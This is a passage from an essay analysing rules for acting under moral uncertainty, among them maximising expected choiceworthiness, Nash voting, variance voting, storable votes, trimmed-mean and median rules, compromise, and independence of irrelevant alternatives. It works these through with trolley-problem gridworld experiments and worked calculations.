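MacAskill and colleagues argue for taking stakes into account with a case about acts and omissions. Suppose someone has 51% credence that harming people is no worse than failing to prevent the same harm, and 49% credence that it is much worse. She could seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. Holding back is slightly wrong if the first view is right, but going ahead is gravely wrong if the second is. Going ahead because of a two-point difference in credence seems reckless, but she would do so if she followed My Favourite Theory or chose whichever action was most likely to be right.

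The example depends on the words "slightly" and "gravely", which compare one theory's wrongs with another's. If the theories are incomparable, it is unclear whether these words mean anything. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend a version of My Favourite Theory, assume that no such comparison is possible. MacAskill similarly replies to Sepielli that there is no fact about which of two incomparable theories has more at stake.

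This seems to concede too much. A theory with an interval scale allows comparisons between its own stakes in different decisions, even if comparing them with another theory's stakes is meaningless. Under utilitarianism, for example, the choice with ten people on the track matters nine times as much as the choice with two, whatever deontology's units are. A rule can therefore give a theory extra influence when its stakes are unusually high and less when they are low, while keeping its overall influence in line with its credence.

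The next difficulty is defining "usual", which requires a set of decisions. MacAskill and colleagues borrow the terms "broad" and "narrow" from Amartya Sen. A broad normalisation covers all conceivable options, and a narrow one covers only the options in the decision at hand. They tentatively prefer narrow normalisation, partly because nobody could work out where an option stands among all conceivable ones. But narrow normalisation loses the comparison between decisions, and when there are only two options, the result always follows the theory with more credence, as it did in Gustafsson's simplest case.

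In their own example, if the two views about acts and omissions were incomparable, narrow variance voting would recommend that the woman harm the many people, because 51 is more than 49. They offer variance voting as a way to make trade-offs between incomparable theories, yet the version they prefer would recommend the action they call reckless. Ecoffet and Lehman's formula averages the variance over the states an agent visits. This makes it neither narrow nor fully broad, so it can preserve some of the stakes sensitivity that the narrow version loses.

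### Nash voting with one trolley problem and with two

Ecoffet and Lehman found that when each episode contained one classic trolley problem, Nash voting followed the theory with the higher credence at every X. Each voter has only one choice to spend its budget on, so it spends all of it whether its theory's stake is 9 or 0.1. The boundary on the plot is therefore a horizontal line at a credence of one half.

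The next experiment had two trolley problems in each episode. After the first, the world reset and the program drew a new X, but the voters did not get their budgets back. Each voter could see how many problems remained, but not what the second X would be. The boundary for the first problem now showed some stakes sensitivity. When few people were on the track, voters did better by saving budget for the second problem, where the stakes would probably be higher.

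If we treat each problem as a single vote with an absolute cost, stakes can make a difference across two problems only when each theory has between one-third and two-thirds of the credence. Suppose deontology has 70%. Its voter can spend half its budget on each problem, for a weighted vote of 0.35 both times. The utilitarian voter gets a weighted vote of only 0.30 even if it spends its whole budget on one problem, so deontology wins both, however many people are on the track. Longer episodes widen the range, because a theory can secure all n problems only if its credence is above n/(n + 1), which is 90% for nine problems.

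Inside the band, no pair of fixed plans is an equilibrium, so each voter has to be somewhat unpredictable. With credences of 60% and 40%, for example, the weaker voter can always win one of the two problems by concentrating on the one the stronger voter has put less of its budget into. But if the stronger voter knows the weaker one's plan, it can win both.

This may partly explain why the boundary in the two-problem test was ragged and kept moving during training. For unstable cases like this one, Ecoffet and Lehman published the plot they subjectively judged to best represent the equilibrium. That plot is fair evidence that linking decisions makes Nash voting respond to stakes, but weak evidence about where the boundary lies. The response disappears at the last problem of an episode, because the voters again have no reason to save their budgets, and the theory with the larger credence-weighted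 budget left wins.

### Storable votes

In *Storable votes*, the economist Casella (2005) proposed a very similar arrangement for human committees that meet regularly, with the European Union in mind. At each meeting, a member may cast her vote or store it for later, and the majority of votes cast decides. This lets members concentrate their votes on the decisions they care about most.

The point of linking decisions in this way is to obtain information that separate votes can't provide. If each voter has one vote for or against a proposal, as Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An experimental study of storable votes*, explain, she can express which side she is on but not how strongly. That remains true through a whole series of proposals if she votes on each one separately. If she has one budget of votes for all of them, a vote spent here is a vote missing elsewhere, and her spending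 shows how much she cares. Ecoffet and Lehman's two tests differ in just this respect. (Bargaining rules link decisions too, by letting theories trade one for another.)

In the working-paper version, Casella (2002) finds that storing votes typically raises expected welfare but does not in general achieve full efficiency. She gives three conditions, any one of which should be enough for a gain: there are enough voters, their preferences are not too polarised, or the series of decisions is long enough. The two-problem trolley test has only two decisions and two voters, who disagree completely whenever X is above 1. It looks unfavourable on all three counts, so Nash voting might respond better to stakes in a richer setting.

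*Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) studies a minority that the majority can always outvote on a single issue. By saving its votes, the minority can win occasionally, but typically only when it cares a great deal and the majority cares little. A theory with 40% credence is in much the same position. This result seems about right for moral uncertainty, since a theory with less credence should sometimes prevail but should have to give up influence over other decisions to do so.

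Storable votes also seem to tolerate imperfect play. When Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2003) tested the scheme with human subjects, efficiency came very close to the equilibrium prediction even though the subjects were not playing equilibrium strategies. Their strategies were monotonic, meaning they cast more votes when they cared more. This is mildly encouraging for Nash voting, where training often fails to reach an equilibrium, although neural networks may go wrong in ways that people don't.

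### The thresholds under variance voting

Variance voting responded to X even with a single trolley problem per episode. A simplified version of the problem, with one decision between switching and doing nothing, shows where the response comes from. (In the gridworld the agent takes several steps and has four movement actions at each, so its boundary need not match these figures exactly.)

Let X vary uniformly from 1 to 10, as it did in training. Utilitarianism's stake, X − 1, then varies uniformly from 0 to 9, and the average of its square is 9²/3 = 27. The square root of this average is the theory's root-mean-square stake, about 5.2. Deontology's stake is always 1, so its root-mean-square stake is 1 as well. With two options, the standard deviation is half the root-mean-square stake. Utilitarianism's vote for switching is therefore (X − 1)/5.2, and deontology's vote against it is 1. If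 p is the credence in utilitarianism, the agent switches when

p · (X − 1)/5.2 > 1 − p,

which is to say, when p is greater than 5.2/(X + 4.2). The threshold is 0.84 for two people, 0.57 for five and 0.37 for ten.

This is the earlier MEC threshold, k/(k + X − 1), with deontology's multiplier k set to 5.2. Variance voting derives the missing exchange rate from the range of X.

The exchange rate therefore depends on the range of X. If X varies uniformly from 1 to 100, utilitarianism's root-mean-square stake is about 57, and the threshold for ten people rises to 0.86. Facing the same choice, an agent with 80% credence in utilitarianism would save the ten if it had trained on the smaller range but let them die if it had trained on the larger one. If the variance were instead computed separately for each X, which would be a narrow normalisation, the number of people would make no difference.

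The table gives the credence in utilitarianism above which the agent switches.

| People on the track | MEC, original numbers | Variance voting, X from 1 to 10 | Variance voting, X from 1 to 100 | Variance voting, each X separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Whether dividing by the standard deviation makes a rule stakes-sensitive depends on the normalisation set, which is the set of options and situations over which one computes that standard deviation. In Ecoffet and Lehman's program, the network that estimates a theory's variance receives the credences as input but not X, so it has to learn an average across all values of X. If it had also received X, it could have learned a separate variance for each number of people, and in the simplified problem this would have removed the response to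 stakes altogether.

Variance voting has an advantage over picking k by hand, because the range of situations an agent faces is a fact about the world, while the size of deontology's unit is arbitrary. But a trained agent's variances reflect the situations in its training, which a designer chose and which may differ from the ones it meets later. A designer who adds some large disasters to the training set for thoroughness would unintentionally reduce utilitarianism's influence in ordinary emergencies.

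### How much one decision can count

Variance voting measures each stake against the theory's other stakes, which limits the weight any one decision can have. If the normalisation set consists of n equally likely decisions, the squares of the theory's stakes add up to n times their average. No single square can be larger than that sum, so no stake can be more than √n times the theory's root-mean-square stake. In the earlier example, where the agent was equally likely to find two people or ten, the utilitarian vote with ten people was 1.41, just under the limit of √2 (about 1.414).

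A theory reaches the cap when everything it has at stake lies in one decision. If the opposing theory has the same amount at stake in every decision, the first theory wins that one decision when its credence is above 1/(1 + √n), where n is the number of decisions. This threshold is 41% for two decisions, 9% for a hundred and about 1% for ten thousand. For example, if there are two people on the track in 99 cases out of 100 and a thousand in the remaining case, utilitarianism needs a credence of 9% to save the thousand and 99% to save the two.

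Enormous stakes thus help a theory only when they are rare. When X varies uniformly from 1 to some maximum, utilitarianism's largest stake is √3 times its root-mean-square stake, so at the maximum it needs a credence of about 37% to prevail, whether the maximum is ten people or ten million. This falls short of Ecoffet and Lehman's own description of stakes sensitivity, in which a very large X should let a small credence prevail.

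### Fanaticism

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) puts no cap on the stakes a theory can assign, so if the credences stay fixed, a theory can decide any outcome by assigning large enough stakes. This leads to fanaticism, the opposite fault to ignoring stakes, in which a theory with very low credence decides the outcome.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the fault with Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which the lie has a value of 9.99, and 1% in a theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If one represents that prohibition as a value of minus infinity, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is minus infinity at any credence in the theory above zero. Doug should also have some tiny credence in a theory that absolutely forbids letting the ten people die. Both of his options then have an expected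 value of minus infinity, and MEC cannot rank one above the other.

Their main reply is that ordinary risk presents the same problem. Someone who gives any credence to an infinitely good heaven, open only to churchgoers, faces it when deciding whether to go to church. They think nobody has found a wholly satisfactory solution for factual uncertainty, and that whatever works there will probably work for moral uncertainty too. They also point out that the infinity depends on how one compares the two theories. If the theories are assumed to agree about how bad a lie is, instead of how good it is to save a life, then saving lives matters infinitely little under absolutism, except to break ties. A small credence in this second comparison would be enough for MEC to let Doug lie.

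The problem can arise without infinite values. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot in a burning building that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. In the right-hand room, it can see a collapsed person who will die before the firefighters arrive unless it controls the flames. The left-hand room has four registered residents, but its door is closed and there is a 50% chance that they are still inside. Utilitarianism favors the left-hand room because the robot would save two people there on average. The robot's version of deontology favors the right-hand room because it includes an absolute duty to save a person in immediate danger.

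The values are −1 for the left room and −2 for the right under utilitarianism, and −10,000 and −1,000 under deontology. The robot has only 1% credence in deontology. Its expected choiceworthiness is

The weighted sums are 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99 for the left room and 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98 for the right.

The robot goes right because deontology contributes 90 to the comparison and utilitarianism contributes only 0.99. With these numbers, the robot would go right at any credence in deontology above about one in nine thousand.

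This is not clearly a mistake. Szabo and colleagues assume that all theories share a single scale, with comparable units and a common zero. On that assumption, the robot runs a 1% risk of doing something 9,000 units worse, and people often accept a small loss to avoid a 1% risk of a terrible one. Szabo and colleagues object partly on political grounds. They treat a theory's credence as a measure of its support in a society, and they doubt that people would trust a robot that may entirely ignore what nearly all of them believe. This reason carries less weight for a single person who is unsure of her own views.

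### A formal definition, and two rules that avoid the fault

Szabo and colleagues define fanaticism as a property of rules, starting from the idea of a dominant subset. A subset of an agent's theories is dominant if applying the rule to that subset alone gives the same ranking of actions as applying it to all the theories, while applying it to the remaining theories alone gives a different ranking. In the robot's case, deontology is a dominant subset under MEC.

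A dominant subset with little credence isn't always a bad sign. If two theories have equal credence and opposite values, a third theory with 1% credence may reasonably break the tie. One such case therefore isn't enough to make a rule fanatical. For a number k between 0 and 0.5, a rule is k-fanatical if, for any theories the agent starts with and any set of actions, one can add theories with a total credence of at most k that form a dominant subset. A rule is "Pascalian", after Pascal's wager, if it is k-fanatical for every such k, however small.

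They prove that MEC is Pascalian, because one can always add a theory whose differences between actions are large enough to outweigh all the other theories. Maximin, which chooses the action whose worst score under any theory is highest, is also Pascalian and ignores credences completely. They then adapt two statistical methods for limiting the influence of outliers.

To calculate the trimmed mean for each action, the agent lists the theories in order of the score they give it. It removes theories from the bottom of the list for as long as their total credence is no more than k, does the same at the top, and averages the remaining scores, weighted by credence. It then chooses the action with the highest average. If k is 0.1, the robot drops deontology, which has 10% credence, for both rooms. This leaves scores of −1 for the left-hand room and −2 for the right, so it goes left. The rule avoids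 fanaticism only for theories with a total credence of k or less. If deontology's credence rises to 11%, the robot goes right again, because that room scores −112 and the left-hand room scores −1,101.

Under the highest median rule, the agent finds each action's median score, which has at most half the credence above it and at most half below, and chooses the action with the highest median. The robot again compares −1 with −2 and goes left. Szabo and colleagues prove that this rule is not k-fanatical for any k below 0.5.

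But a theory with more than half the credence always supplies the median, so it determines the choice no matter what is at stake for the other theories. In the classic trolley problem, the highest-median rule would give the same horizontal boundary as Nash voting with one decision. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a serious drawback. They think a trimmed rule with a moderate k is probably best, though they leave open what k should be.

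Neither rule helps with incomparable theories, because both rank scores from different theories in a single list. They require even more comparability than MEC does. Suppose three theories have equal credence, and their scores for actions A and B are (0, 8), (10, 0), and (4, 5). The medians are 4 for A and 5 for B, so the agent chooses B. Now add 20 to both of the third theory's scores, which doesn't change its preferences. The medians become 10 and 8, so the agent chooses A. Under MEC, adding a constant to one theory's scores never changes the choice.

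Variance voting limits fanaticism without a common scale. Within a single two-action decision, it is not k-fanatical for any k below 0.5, since theories with less than half the credence between them can't outvote one that has the rest. Over a larger normalisation set, a low-credence theory can win, but only within the cap. If the robot's two theories are incomparable, the figure of 10,000 has no meaning by itself, and the result depends on how deontology's stake in this choice compares with its stakes in others. If utilitarianism has a typical amount at stake, deontology could win with 1% credence only if its stake were more than 99 times its root-mean-square stake. That is possible only if such choices make up fewer than about one in 9,800 of those the robot faces, and a firefighting robot will presumably find people in immediate danger more often than that.

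## Compromise

When an episode contains a single decision, Nash voting has another fault besides ignoring stakes. It never picks an action that both theories rank second, even if both rate it almost as high as their first choice.

### What counts as a compromise

A voting rule can compromise if it can choose an action that several theories rank highly but none ranks first. Ecoffet and Lehman call the lack of this ability the "No Compromise" flaw and give an example where it looks absurd. Three actions score 0, 99 and 100 under one theory, and 100, 99 and 0 under another. The middle action is only one point below the maximum under each theory. If the two scales are comparable, a credence-weighted sum selects it at any credence between 1% and 99%, but a rule with the flaw can never select it.

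Tossing a coin between the two extreme actions is not a compromise in this sense, because it gives each theory an expected score of 50, while the middle action gives each 99 for certain. Like Nash voting, rules that pick a theory at random and then follow it are flawed because they only ever choose some theory's favourite action.

Compromise concerns how a voting rule treats a good middle option when one exists, whether or not that option comes from splitting a resource. A foundation that is unsure whether animals or people matter more could divide its money between them in proportion to its credences. This split is one more option, and each theory may rank it high or low. If half a dose of a drug cures nobody, giving half to each of two patients is a bad option under any theory that values their recovery. Many choices offer nothing to divide, as when a trolley must go down one track or the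 other.

The compromise property is weak because it only requires a rule to sometimes choose a middle option. A rule that always chose the middle option would satisfy it but would be bad, so we also need to know when a middle option should win.

### The case for middle options

MacAskill and colleagues describe Rebecca, who has equal credence in two theories of what makes a life go well, one based on pleasure and the other on self-realization. She can choose a decadent life with vast pleasure and little self-realization, or a secluded life of study with the reverse. She can also choose a middle path with all the pleasure of the first life except one cocktail on the beach, and all the self-realization of the second except one morning of contemplation. It seems clear that she should take the middle path.

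In their moral example, Susan has a drug that could help a human or a chimpanzee. She has 50% credence that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and 50% that it has significant value. Giving the whole drug to either patient is permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while splitting it is slightly wrong on both. My Favourite Theory permits giving the whole drug to either patient but not splitting it. A related rule, My Favourite Option, picks the option most likely to be permissible, so it also excludes splitting, which is certain to be impermissible. But splitting the drug is the only way for Susan to avoid a 50% risk of a grave wrong.

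Susan then knowingly does something wrong, which conflicts with the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's view that a morally conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. MacAskill and colleagues think this principle is easy to confuse with a weaker one, that such a person never does what she believes to be wrong *instead of* something she believes to be right. Susan doesn't violate the weaker principle, since she has no belief about which of the other two options is right. This reply seems convincing to me only because splitting the drug is so much less wrong than the alternatives. If it were nearly as wrong, she would gain very little by choosing an option she is certain is wrong.

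### Whether being in the middle is a merit

Rebecca's middle option is attractive because it is nearly as good under each theory as that theory's best option. None of this shows that being in the middle makes an option better. A middle option that is mediocre under both theories is harder to defend, and maximizing a weighted sum never selects one.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, criticise maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) for ruling out some compromises. They plot each option as a point, with its choiceworthiness under one theory on the horizontal axis and under the other on the vertical axis. Suppose two options lie at (10, 1) and (1, 10), so that each is barely tolerable under one of the theories, and a third lies at (5, 5). With equal weights, the extremes score 5.5 and the middle option scores 5. Changing the weights only raises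 one of the extremes further. In general, no choice of credences or exchange rate lets a middle option win if it lies below the straight line joining the extremes. Newberry and Ord have a strong intuition that neither extreme is acceptable in such a case, and they prefer a procedure in which imagined delegates of the theories bargain and settle on the middle option.

But a coin toss between the extremes has an expected value of 5.5 under both theories, more than the 5 they assign to the middle option. If the numbers also represent each theory's preferences over gambles, as Ecoffet and Lehman assume, then both theories prefer the coin toss. A rule that chose the middle option anyway would override their unanimous preference.

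The best defence of the middle option is that the agent may have a reason of her own to avoid a gamble that ends in a grave wrong according to one of the theories. MacAskill and colleagues say that if some aversion to risk is the right response to factual uncertainty, it is also the right response to moral uncertainty. Without such an argument, it seems reasonable to require only that a rule be able to choose middle options above the line.

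In the double trolley problem, switching is usually such an option. With ten people on the main track, a coin toss between pushing the man and doing nothing has an expected value of −5.5 under utilitarianism and −2 under deontology, while switching scores −2 and −1. Switching is above the line between the other two actions when X, the number of people on the main track, is greater than 7/3. If X is between 2 and 7/3, switching still ranks second under both theories, but both prefer some gamble between the other two actions.

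### What the agents did in the double trolley problem

One experiment with the double layout added a third set of values, an "altered" deontology, to the two given earlier.

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology | "Altered" deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the large man | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| Switch | −2 | −1 | −4 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 | 0 |

Ecoffet and Lehman expected agents trained with a rule capable of compromise to flip the switch when the two credences were close. Agents trained with Nash voting pushed the man when utilitarianism had more credence and did nothing when deontology had more. Apart from minor artefacts in the plot, they never flipped the switch. Agents trained with variance voting flipped it over a wide band of credences, which widened as the number of people rose.

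Ecoffet and Lehman blame tactical voting, which is easier when a voter has learned its opponent's preferences in training. They therefore also trained voters that were given their own theory but not their opponent's. In each training episode, the program randomly assigned each voter utilitarianism, deontology or the altered deontology in the table, which they invented for the purpose and do not propose as a serious ethical theory. When they then tested utilitarianism against ordinary deontology, the agent occasionally switched, and they conclude that the flaw is partly due to tactical voting. However, training was unstable in this experiment, and they again selected the plot by eye.

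### Why a majority never has to compromise

Nash voting provably ignores compromises in a single decision. Suppose there are two theories, each voter has a budget of 1, and votes have an absolute cost. Let c > 1/2 be the larger credence.

The voter for the theory with the higher credence, c, can put its whole budget on that theory's favourite action. After weighting, this action leads every other by c. The other voter can vote for a rival action, against the favourite, or both, but its one unit of budget can narrow the gap by at most 1 − c. Since 1 − c is less than c, the favourite wins whatever the other voter does.

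The first voter can therefore always secure its theory's favourite option, so no outcome that gives it anything less can be an equilibrium. This means that in equilibrium Nash voting chooses exactly what My Favourite Theory would choose. The agent pushes the man if its credence in utilitarianism is 51% and lets the trolley run if it is 49%. The proof doesn't use the scores for switching, so the result holds however close those scores are to the best.

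The same argument works for any number of theories if one has more than half the credence, because the others together can close the gap by at most 1 − c. Newberry and Ord make a similar observation about plurality voting, in which a group with more than 50% of the votes doesn't need to bargain.

My Favourite Theory's problems also arise with Nash voting. An agent using Nash voting with a fresh budget for each choice would go up in both branches of Gustafsson's example, though both theories prefer the plan of always going down.

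The proof also casts doubt on the experiment with unknown opponents. A voter with more than half the credence doesn't need to know whom it faces, since putting everything on its favourite works against any opponent. So ignorance of the opponent can't by itself produce compromise in a single decision with an absolute cost. It could matter in the gridworld, where agents make several moves in each episode and a voter may have to guess when its opponent will spend its budget. The voters may also just not have learned to play well.

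### Three theories, none with a majority

Nash voting can produce a compromise when no theory has more than half the credence. Suppose three theories have credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and score four actions as follows.

| Action | First theory (0.4) | Second theory (0.3) | Third theory (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| D | 5 | 9 | 9 |

No theory ranks D first. If the second and third voters both put their whole budgets on D, it gets 0.6 and wins, because the first voter has only 0.4. Neither of the smaller voters gains by moving its budget away from D. If the second voter moved its budget to B, the totals would be 0.4 for A and 0.3 each for B and D, so A would win, and the second voter's theory scores A at 1 and D at 9. It could not make B beat A by spending its budget any other way. Both smaller voters backing D is therefore an equilibrium,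 and it selects D as a compromise.

There is another equilibrium, in which every voter backs its own theory's favourite and A wins with 0.4. Neither of the smaller voters can improve on this alone. Both would do much better if they moved to D together, but training that adjusts each voter separately can't reliably coordinate such a move. So whether Nash voting compromises here depends on which equilibrium training reaches. Ecoffet and Lehman never put more than two theories in the same episode, so their experiments neither confirm nor rule out such compromises.

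### A gap in the proof under quadratic cost

With a quadratic cost, a small majority is no longer enough to guarantee the result. To keep its favourite of three actions ahead of both rivals, a voter does best to give the favourite about 0.82 votes and each rival about −0.41. This uses up its budget of 1 and creates a lead of √1.5, or about 1.22, over both. The opposing voter needs to lift only one rival above the favourite. It can give that rival about 0.71 votes and the favourite about −0.71, which closes a gap of √2, or about 1.41.

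A theory with credence c can therefore guarantee its favourite only if 1.22c is greater than 1.41(1 − c), which means c must be above about 0.54. When the credences lie between about 0.46 and 0.54, neither theory can guarantee anything. With more actions this range widens, but never beyond 0.41 to 0.59.

Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 0.52 in the double trolley problem, and its voter plays the protective strategy just described. The deontological voter can make doing nothing win by voting for it and against pushing. The utilitarian voter can then make pushing win by voting 0.71 for it and −0.71 against doing nothing. The deontological voter can no longer make doing nothing win, but it can make switching win by voting for switching and against pushing, which scores −1 for deontology instead of −4. The utilitarian voter can respond by voting against switching, and so on. Apart from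 exact ties, no pair of fixed votes within this range is an equilibrium.

When Ecoffet and Lehman trained Nash voters with a quadratic cost, the agent did switch near the line where the credences are equal. They set this result aside as a product of unstable training, partly because agents trained with the same cost also told the guard a pointless lie in another layout. The calculation suggests that some of the switching may have a different source. With no stable point to settle on, two networks that keep adapting to each other would keep changing their votes and would pass through some that select the compromise. The match is only suggestive, since a gridworld episode has four possible moves at each of several steps, and the calculation has one vote among three outcomes.

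Even if this explanation is right, the compromise is fragile. It occurs only when the credences are nearly equal, and the action depends on where the voters are in the cycle. Linking decisions doesn't obviously help. When Ecoffet and Lehman ran the double trolley problem twice per episode with a single budget, as in their test of stakes, training was so unstable that they could not tell whether an equilibrium existed.

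### The band of compromise under variance voting

Variance voting prevents voters from exaggerating slight preferences, so a second-best action keeps most of its support. A single decision among the three outcomes shows how wide the resulting band is.

For a given X, the variance of the utilitarian scores −1, −2 and −X is (2X² − 6X + 6)/9. If X varies uniformly from 1 to 10, this averages 47/9, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.29. The deontological scores −4, −1 and 0 have a standard deviation of about 1.70 whatever X is.

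Let p be the credence in utilitarianism. The agent prefers switching to doing nothing when

p · (X − 2)/2.29 > (1 − p) · 1/1.70,

and it prefers pushing to switching when

p · 1/2.29 > (1 − p) · 3/1.70.

The second condition doesn't involve X, so the agent starts pushing at a utilitarian credence of about 0.80 however many people are on the track. The first condition sets the lowest credence at which the agent switches, which falls as X rises. With three people, the agent switches at credences from 0.57 to 0.80, and with ten, from 0.14 to 0.80.

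The table compares this band with those of other rules.

| People on the track | MEC, original numbers | Variance voting, X from 1 to 10 | Variance voting, each X separately | Nash voting, absolute cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.80 | 0.32 to 0.59 | never |
| 5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.31 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.75 | never |
| 10 | 0.11 to 0.75 | 0.14 to 0.80 | 0.23 to 0.88 | never |

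All the weighted sums have a band, even the version of variance voting that treats each X separately and so ignores stakes when there are only two actions. Compromise is less demanding than stakes sensitivity because it doesn't require comparing one decision with others. Changing the exchange rate between the theories moves the band, but for every positive rate the band exists exactly when X is greater than 7/3, which is also when switching lies above the line between the extremes.

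With ten people at risk, the band includes credences that are far from even. At 15% credence in utilitarianism, the agent kills two people to save ten, despite 85% credence in a theory that ranks doing nothing first. Under deontology, the loss from switching is small compared with the loss from pushing, while under utilitarianism the gain from switching is nearly as large as it could be. Whether this is a sensible compromise or an intrusion on the better-supported theory depends on how seriously one takes the −1. If the −1 stands for a killing that a theory flatly forbids, calling it a small loss already assumes that the compromise is sensible.

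### Which compromises people prefer

With a weighted sum, a large enough gain to one theory can always make up for a loss to another. Multiplying the theories' gains instead penalises options that leave any theory with almost no gain. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which of these two methods better matches people's judgments about groups.

Participants were asked to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. Depending on the version, the proposals would shorten the wait for an appointment, shorten the journey to it, lower its cost or lengthen people's lives. Participants chose the "best compromise". In one example, a proposal cuts the cost of a visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another cuts it by $51 for everyone. Adding the three groups' savings favours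 the first proposal (203 to 153), while multiplying them favours the second (132,651 to 10,201).

The main experiment used gains of 1, 51 or 101. The two methods disagreed in only 162 of the 19,657 possible scenarios of this kind, and Moore and colleagues drew 18 of those at random. When they generated gains from the whole range between 1 and 101, the methods disagreed about 17% of the time.

Because the comparison involves nine numbers, some participants also saw charts. One chart showed the sum of a proposal's gains as the area of its bars, and the other showed their product as the volume of a box. The researchers recruited people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and admitted only the 646 out of 3,239 who answered all 13 screening questions correctly. Each version of the survey received 216 responses to the scenarios where the methods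 disagree and 132 to scenarios where they agree.

| Chart shown | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the shared option when both methods agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) | 97 (73%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) | 85 (64%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) | 100 (76%) |
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) | 56 (42%) |

Guessing would give 33%. The preference for the product is large, and it was strongest among people who saw only the area chart, even though that chart should have nudged them towards the sum. The result without charts is harder to interpret. When both methods recommended the same option, participants who saw no charts chose it only 42% of the time, so many of them may not have based their choices on the numbers.

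Moore and colleagues also compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. Participants favoured the product wherever the two differed, but at two of the moderate penalties tested, the product and the sum never differed. The data therefore show that people dislike leaving a group with almost nothing, but can't show that anything like multiplication explains this dislike.

This is weaker evidence about moral theories than about groups. It can be unfair to a group to gain one dollar while others gain a hundred, but it isn't unfair to a theory to lose a vote, as Sepielli pointed out against equal say, and at most one of the competing theories is right. The groups' gains also come in a common unit, which incomparable theories lack. Multiplying gains removes the need for a common unit, since changing one theory's unit multiplies every product by the same factor, so their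 ranking stays the same. But it requires a baseline from which to measure the gains. In the trolley problem, the natural baseline is doing nothing, and every other action is then a loss by deontology's standard.

People asked for the "best compromise" may also pick an even-handed option that they would not pick if asked what to do. And since the groups were always equal in size, the experiment doesn't show how far a group with 80% of the support should give way to one with 20%, which is the question that unequal credences raise.

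Moore and colleagues note that the formal methods also apply to conflicts within one person, but that the assumptions may not. A closer test would give participants Susan's problem with varying credences and degrees of wrongness, and ask what she should do. If they still chose middle options that lie below the line between the extremes, that would be some evidence for an aversion to moral risk that no weighted sum can represent.

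## Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Variance voting can find compromises because its votes depend on how a theory rates every available action, not just the one it rates highest. For the same reason, an action that the agent would never take can affect which of the other actions wins. This seems to violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), although economists use that name for at least three different conditions.

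### Three conditions with one name

Kenneth Arrow's condition, from his work on voting around 1950, requires a group's ranking of options A and B to depend only on how each voter ranks A against B. The set of options is fixed, but voters' preferences may vary. If some voters change only where they rank a third option, C, the group must still rank A and B as it did before.

The second condition concerns changes to the menu while preferences stay fixed. Amartya Sen called it property alpha. It requires a rule that chooses an option from a large menu to choose the same option from any smaller menu that contains it. In his example, if the world champion in some game is a Pakistani, he must also be the champion of Pakistan. Ecoffet and Lehman instead describe enlarging the menu: if an agent chooses A rather than B in some state, adding a new action, with no other changes, should not lead it to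 choose B. For a rule that always picks exactly one action, the two statements are equivalent.

John Nash used the third condition in his theory of bargaining, which is separate from the Nash equilibrium that Nash voting is named after. Suppose two parties can choose among several agreements and know what each will get if they fail to agree. If they would settle on one agreement, they should still settle on it when some of the others become unavailable. This resembles property alpha, but it applies to sets of possible gains, measured relative to the outcome without an agreement. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky later proposed a solution that deliberately violates this condition. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained, so removing one party's best agreement can change the outcome even if nobody expected to reach that agreement.

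People often confuse the first two conditions. Arrow illustrated his with a candidate who dies after an election, which changes the set of candidates and not the voters' preferences. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) always satisfies property alpha but violates Arrow's condition. It satisfies property alpha because an action's weighted sum depends only on that action, so adding or removing others can't affect it. It violates Arrow's condition because, with the original deontological numbers and 30% credence in utilitarianism, MEC switches to save ten people but not to save two, although each theory ranks the two actions the same way in both cases.

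Arrow's condition therefore rules out stakes sensitivity in the classic trolley problem. Anyone who thinks the number of people should matter has to reject the condition, and shouldn't regret doing so. The gridworlds test the menu condition, and from here on, "IIA" refers to that condition.

### Whether an unused option can be relevant

Suppose someone would divert the trolley, but would let it run if she also had a doomsday button that she would never press. She seems to have no reason to change her choice, because the button doesn't affect who is on either track or what happens to them.

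A reader also raises a practical worry in a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory*, a post about how an agent should act when unsure of its own utility function. If unused options affect the result, whoever writes the list of options can rig the result. They could reduce a moral theory's influence by adding impossible outcomes that it rates as extremely good or bad and that its rival rates as nearly neutral.

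In some apparent counterexamples, the menu carries information about the options on it. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon rather than steak. When he learns that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs, he switches to steak because he now thinks the cook is probably good. His switch is sensible, but the new dishes changed his beliefs about the steak. Ecoffet and Lehman's phrase "with no other changes" excludes such cases.

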